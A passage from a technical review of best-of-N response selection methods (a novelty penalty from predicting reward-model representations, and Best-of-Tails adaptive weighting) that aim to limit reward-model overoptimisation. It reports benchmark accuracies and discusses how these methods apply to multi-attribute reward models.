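A reward model is more likely to misjudge responses that differ from its training data. An early remedy, regularised best-of-N (2024), gives each candidate a bonus for resembling the others. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 512 candidates make 130,816 pairs.

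Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid the pairwise comparison. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical base-model responses. At selection time, they rank candidates by

score − λ × squared prediction error

A large prediction error suggests that the response is unusual. Training requires prompts but no labels, and scoring adds about as much compute as running the reward model.

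The predictor was trained on GSM8K and tested on it and two other benchmarks, with Llama-3.2-3B as the base model and OASST as the reward model. Each cell shows accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
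| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty added 3.3 points at the best N and 9.6 points at N = 512, one of the clearest improvements over a well-chosen N. But on the harder tests, the selector performed best when it picked the most typical response without using the reward model.

Some of the benefit may come from catching formatting errors. In one example, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first of 1,000 by reward score and 996th after the penalty. A predictor trained on correctly formatted answers can flag such an answer without detecting errors in its reasoning.

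Larger predictors matched the reward model's representation more closely but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well. Predicting the output of a random network, a common technique for detecting novelty, also did worse. At a penalty weight of 0.8 and N = 512, it reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for predicting the reward model's representation.

### Adapting to the tail of the scores

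Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the rule for each prompt. They use a family of weights built on the function

(1 + (α − 1)x)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential e^x of soft selection. At α = 2 it is 1 + x, which grows linearly, as in pessimism. For x = 5, the values are 148 near α = 1, 12 at α = 1.5 and 6 at α = 2.

The method chooses between them based on how the scores cluster near their maximum. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, it assumes that the share of responses within a distance g of the maximum is g^(1/κ). One response in 10,000 then scores above 0.9 when κ = 0.25, compared with 56% when κ = 4. Hsu and colleagues call the high-κ case heavy-tailed, which differs from the earlier use of the term for rare, very large errors. The method estimates κ from the scores with a standard statistic, the Hill estimator, and selects more boldly when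 κ is low and more cautiously when it is high.

Hsu and colleagues report that their method outperforms plain, soft, pessimistic and regularised best-of-N on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. It needs no labels, but the shape of the scores alone doesn't show whether the top responses are good. The spread of the top scores also did poorly in the audit of checkable answers.

### Using these rules with several attributes

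None of these methods works with separate attribute scores. The tests of soft and pessimistic selection included ArmoRM but used only its final weighted score. The tests of HedgeTune, Best-of-Poisson, caution and logged-data selection used reward models with a single score. Best-of-Tails and regularised best-of-N take one score by design. Sriraman and Block's paper is theoretical.

All of these rules can run on an aggregate score, where they would limit the damage from rare, badly overrated totals, but they can't stop a high score on one attribute from making up for a low score on another. In the example with candidates W to Z, every cautious rule still returns W at least 46% of the time because its helpfulness makes up for its errors. Plain BoN on the lower of the two attributes always returns X. The example favours this rule because it defines true reward as the minimum of the two attributes,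 but it shows that the aggregation rule can matter more than the amount of smoothing.

Changing the aggregation rule also changes the strength of soft and pessimistic selection. The mean of five independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.45. Selection with the same τ or β is then much weaker, so a developer has to retune the parameter. Choosing from the top N/M candidates avoids this problem because it uses only ranks.

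If five independent attributes are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, each has κ = 1, but their minimum has κ = 0.2. Best-of-Tails would therefore favour high scores more strongly when selecting on the minimum than on a single attribute, even if the minimum's top scores were no more reliable.

Caution suits a multi-attribute model with a shared backbone fairly well, because one predictor could flag responses that are unfamiliar to all the attribute heads. The predictor would miss errors on ordinary responses, such as those caused by a general preference for length, and it wouldn't show which attribute's score to distrust.

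Logged data could also help developers choose an aggregation rule. The weights in Schweisthal and colleagues' method depend only on how a rule ranks the responses, so a developer could use the same logs to compare a plain mean, fixed weights and a minimum at several values of N. The confidence bounds would have to cover every combination of rule and N, and the logged outcome would have to reflect everything the user cares about.
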